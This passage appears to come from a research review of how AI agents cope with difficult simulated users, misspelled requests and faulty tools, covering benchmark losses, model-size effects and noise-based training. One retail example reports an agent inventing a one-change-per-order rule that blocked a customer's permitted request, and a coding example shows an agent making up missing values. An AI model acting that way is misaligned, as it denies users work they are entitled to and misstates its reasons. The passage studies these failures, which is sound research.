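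These figures describe users chosen because they cause trouble, and most customers will be easier to serve. The result also depends on which model plays the user. When two other models played the same telecom persona, GPT-5.4's loss shrank from 25.3 points to 4.3 and 4.9. In delivery, it fell from 25.0 points to 12.5 and 5.8. Part of the original loss evidently came from how the original simulator interpreted its instructions.

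### How piecemeal requests lead to mistakes

Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of conversations to see what the difficult users did. In each pair, the agent succeeded at a task with the default user and failed the same task with an evolved persona. In the customer service tasks, the most common behaviours were giving too little information (28.1% of the labels), adding requests during the conversation (21.9%) and insisting on one small step at a time (20.8%). In VitaBench, added requests made up 54.9% of the labels.

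In the failures that the researchers selected, when users added requests late, agents had often settled on the first workable option or wrongly treated a tool as unavailable. When users said little or left the agent's mistakes uncorrected, agents often accepted a customer's description without checking it. These are associations, and each user behaviour also accompanied several other agent errors.

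In one retail task, a customer wanted a different laptop sent to a New York address already on file, and also wanted to change the watch in another order. The default user explained all this early on, and the agent made every change. The evolved persona mentioned the laptop first and the address later, but the agent still had all the details before it acted. It then wrongly said that the rules allowed only one change per order and made the customer choose between the new address and the new laptop. One pair of conversations can't prove that the order of the details caused the mistake, but it shows that an agent can fail even with complete and correct information.

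In one coding task, an agent guessed missing details instead of asking again. The user wanted a program to describe the weather from the temperature and wind speed. The agent asked about units, thresholds and phrasing in a single message, and the user replied only that the units weren't specified. The agent then made up the thresholds. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, its program returned "freezing with a light breeze" instead of the correct "cold and gentle". The default user had given the thresholds when asked, so a second, narrower question would probably have been enough.

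### Are the simulated users to blame?

A difficult simulated user that contradicts its own instructions can make an agent look bad, so Xie and colleagues had people check 150 failed conversations that had passed the automatic tests. The user had kept to the task in 148 of them, and in 143 of those the reviewers could identify a specific mistake by the agent. This is good evidence that most of these failures were real, though the reviewers didn't see the conversations that the automatic tests had rejected.

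Other simulators are less reliable. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026) reports average losses of 4 to 20% on τ-bench tasks when simulated users had traits such as impatience or confusion. Xie and colleagues checked 872 τ-bench conversations and found that the simulated user had made a serious error in 28.0% of them, most often by contradicting a task requirement. Simulator errors may therefore account for some of the reported loss.

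Users who were merely difficult did less harm than the evolved personas. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2026) report that agents did significantly worse with simulated users who were hard to deal with but still supplied everything the task required. Xie and colleagues tested two agents with four of these behaviours in telecom, airline, retail and delivery tasks. Users who sent their messages in fragments lowered success by only about 2 points on average, and in two of the eight combinations of agent and task domain, the agents did better than with the default user.

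## Do stronger models or training on noisy requests reduce the errors?

Larger models complete more misspelled requests than smaller ones, but only because they complete more requests of every kind. In AgentRobustBench, typos lowered accuracy by about as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Training on noisy requests has produced clearer gains, mostly in how agents cope with faulty tools. It is still unclear whether this training helps agents understand misspelled requests.

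### Typo losses by model size

Zhou and colleagues tested three families of models in more than one size. MUA-RL and LoopTool are versions of Qwen3 with extra training in tool use.

| Family | Size | Clean | Misspelled | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B | 67.3% | 58.8% | 8.5 | 12.7% |
| | 14B | 74.9% | 64.3% | 10.6 | 14.1% |
| | 32B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 10.1 | 13.3% |
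| MUA-RL | 8B | 67.8% | 60.3% | 7.5 | 11.1% |
| | 14B | 62.8% | 56.3% | 6.5 | 10.4% |
| | 32B | 68.3% | 59.8% | 8.5 | 12.5% |
| LoopTool | 8B | 71.4% | 58.3% | 13.1 | 18.3% |
| | 32B | 77.9% | 67.3% | 10.6 | 13.5% |

The three 8B models lost 58 correct calls to typos in total, the same number as the three 32B models. Only LoopTool lost fewer at 32B than at 8B.

Qwen3-32B got 65.3% of the misspelled requests right, compared with 58.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the larger model is still the better choice for users who make typos. But Qwen3-32B did slightly worse on misspelled requests than Qwen3-8B did on clean ones.

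With only 199 requests, the test could easily miss a moderate benefit. Qwen3-32B lost about 1.5 points more than Qwen3-8B. If each loss has the 5.7-point paired margin estimated earlier, the margin on the difference is about 8 points (√(5.7² + 5.7²)). Quadrupling the size could therefore have done anything from reducing the loss by about 6 points to increasing it by about 9.

### Why weaker models can look more robust

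A weak model can lose fewer percentage points to typos because it makes fewer correct calls to begin with. If typos turn one in ten correct calls into errors, a model that starts at 90% accuracy loses 9 points and one that starts at 50% loses 5, though both lose 10% of their correct calls.

Even the relative loss can make a weak model look more robust than it is. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the lowest clean score in the test, 51.8%, and also the smallest relative loss, 5.8%, compared with 12.8% for o4-mini. The requests a weak model gets right are probably the easiest ones, with one obvious tool and simple values, and typos may cause fewer errors on those requests. A better comparison would use only the requests that every model gets right when they are clean.

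### Size helps more in tests without tools

In ordinary language tasks, larger models lost less performance to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that at a typo rate of 10%, the relative loss was 9.9% for small Gemma models and 3.7% for large ones.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar trend in small models that choose one answer from a list. Heavy typos changed 16.0% of the choices made by a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% of those made by one with 9 billion, though the two models differ in more than size. Typos also changed more of Qwen3.5-4B's choices when it answered in JSON, the format that many tool calls use, than when it answered with a single token (14.9% versus 10.7%).

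Typos in values such as names might explain why AgentRobustBench shows no such trend. A larger model may be better at recognising "mutaiton", but if the typo generator has turned a doctor's name into "Dr. Smmith", being larger doesn't help the model determine how the doctor spells it.

### Capability and robustness in newer models

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues compared the relative losses of ten newer models with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

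| Model | Index | Relative loss, APEX-Agents | Relative loss, Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
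| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% | 22.1% |

On average, the top three models lost less than half as much as the other seven. Across all ten, however, the link between capability and robustness is weak. These figures give a rank correlation of about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

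Models of similar capability differed widely. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. On Toolathlon they were almost level.

Some of this variation is probably noise, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, and if it had solved one fewer, its relative loss would have been about 41% instead of 55.6%. The index scores are also approximate, because Xu and colleagues used the best published score for each model family and didn't always know which reasoning setting their own runs matched.

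The losses cover all 12 of AgentPerturb's changes, but only three of those alter the user's message. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether more capable models handle users' mistakes better, and even less about typos.

### Training a small model on altered requests

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the weakness through training. They started from ToolRL, an existing method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to call tools. The model attempts each request four times, and a program gives each attempt up to one point for its format and up to three for the right tool and values.

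Their version, ToolRL-DR, keeps the method but changes the training requests. "DR" stands for domain randomization, a robotics technique in which engineers vary a simulator's lighting, friction and other conditions to better prepare a robot for the real world. ToolRL-DR's training requests include 16 of the benchmark's 22 changes, in equal shares. Typos are one of the 16, so only about 250 of the roughly 4,000 requests contain them. The training requests don't overlap with the test.

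All four models below have 3 billion parameters and the same starting point, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Practice material | Clean | Misspelled | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ToolRL training | 60.8% | 55.8% | 5.0 |
| Clean requests | 63.8% | 56.3% | 7.5 |
| Half clean, half altered (DR-Mixed) | 65.8% | 57.3% | 8.5 |
| All altered (DR-Full) | 64.3% | 60.3% | 4.0 |

DR-Full got eight more of the 199 misspelled requests right than the model trained on clean requests. Misspellings also lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points less, but each model's drop has a published margin of error of about 9.5 points, so chance could explain the difference.

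The mixed model's result is another reason for doubt. If training on typos steadily reduced the loss, DR-Mixed should fall between the other two trained models, but it lost the most. Zhou and colleagues say that it does fall between them on altered wording in general, but their table shows average losses of 2.0 points for clean training, 4.9 for mixed and 0.9 for fully altered.

The benefit is much clearer for misleading tools, where DR-Full lost 33.1 points and the clean-trained model lost 45.0. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that training can carry over to problems the model hasn't practised. When they left misleading tools out of the training, accuracy on them still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, though it reached 30.3% when the training included them.

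### Practising with difficult users and faulty tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues trained larger models on whole conversations using NoisyAgent, a method they presented in *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026). Wang and colleagues had called for this kind of training in AgentNoiseBench, and several people worked on both projects.

The model attempts each practice task dozens of times. At first every attempt is clean. Later, some attempts have a simulated user who is vague, inconsistent or long-winded, or tools that fail or return incomplete, misleading or unnecessary results. Whenever the success rate on these noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, the software makes the noise harsher and adds it to more attempts, up to half of the total.

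Noisy attempts fail more often than clean ones, so NoisyAgent scores the two groups separately. An attempt's score is (*r* − μ)/σ, where *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *r* in its own group. Suppose 75% of clean attempts and 25% of noisy ones succeed. A clean success then scores 0.58 and a noisy success 1.73, so the model learns more from the noisy success. If NoisyAgent pooled two equally sized groups, both successes would score 1.

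The next table averages the published success rates over six kinds of task: retail, airline, telecom, food delivery, in-store services and travel. The middle column is for GSPO, the same reinforcement learning method without noise.

| Model | Test | Before training | Clean practice | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Noisy | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| | Clean | 19.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
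| Qwen3-32B | Noisy | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| | Clean | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.7% |

Training with NoisyAgent raised scores on noisy tests by nearly 4 points for the smaller model and nearly 5 for the larger one, compared with training without noise. It also raised scores on clean tests by between 1 and 2 points, and it scored higher in all 24 comparisons by task, model and test. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training itself, with or without noise. Training also mattered more than model size here, since the 8B model trained with noise beat the untrained 32B model on noisy tests.

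Mixing in clean attempts seems essential. On food delivery tasks, the 8B model succeeded in 21.5% of noisy runs after training with the full method, 16.0% after only clean practice, and 13.3% when every practice attempt was noisy. Keeping the noise at a fixed difficulty gave 20.0%, so gradually increasing the difficulty helped little, if at all.

The paper is unclear about which tasks were used for training. The main text describes synthetic tasks, but an appendix lists τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which are also the test benchmarks. If the appendix is right, the scores may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar tasks, though the comparison with training on clean requests would still be fair. The training noise also closely resembles the test noise.

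### Did the models learn to repair, persist or ask?

The best evidence of improvement is that the model tries again more often after a tool error. AgentRobustBench includes six tests in which the first tool call returns an error, with 1,194 attempts per model. ToolRL-DR's training data contained no such errors, yet failures fell from 808 with clean training to 702 with fully altered training. Failures with no second call fell from 380 to 240, while those with a wrong second call rose from 428 to 462, so most of the extra second calls appear to have worked.

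Repeating a failed call is sometimes the wrong response. In one of the six tests, the call fails with an error for invalid or expired user credentials. The scorer gives full marks for repeating the call and none for asking the user for new credentials. Altered training raised the score on this test from 10.6% to 21.6%, but with a real account the repeated call would probably fail again.

NoisyAgent's model also seemed better at completing tasks. In one retail task with faulty tools, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model found both orders, then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model returned both items. In 78% of 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model gathered the information but didn't take the final action. Because the comparison is with an untrained model, ordinary training might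 have fixed the problem just as well.

Neither experiment shows that models learned to ask users questions. ToolRL-DR awards points for matching a listed call, which gives a model little incentive to ask. NoisyAgent is more promising, because its vague users could answer questions. In noisy retail tasks, its model wrote about twice as much as the model trained without noise and made fewer tool calls (11.4 per conversation instead of 13.7). The extra text could include useful questions, but the researchers didn't count them. They also didn't report results for user noise and tool noise separately, so the gains may have come mainly from handling faulty tools.

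As for repairing wording, ToolRL-DR's result is inconclusive and NoisyAgent's practice noise contained no misspellings.

### Which current models have typo results?

None of the leading models on sale at the end of 2026 has a separate score for misspelled tool requests in these studies.

| Models | Misspellings in the test | Separate typo score? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRobustBench's 21 models, including Qwen3.5-9B and o4-mini | Two to four typos in each request | Yes |
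| GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the other eight models in AgentPerturb | Some messages, mixed with other slips | No |
| GPT-5.6-terra, in the email and workplace tests | Some of the ungrammatical requests | No |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | None | No |

GPT-5.6-terra was tested on requests with misspellings and faulty grammar, but its scores don't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear only in the tests of mistaken identity and clarifying questions, where the users spelled everything correctly.
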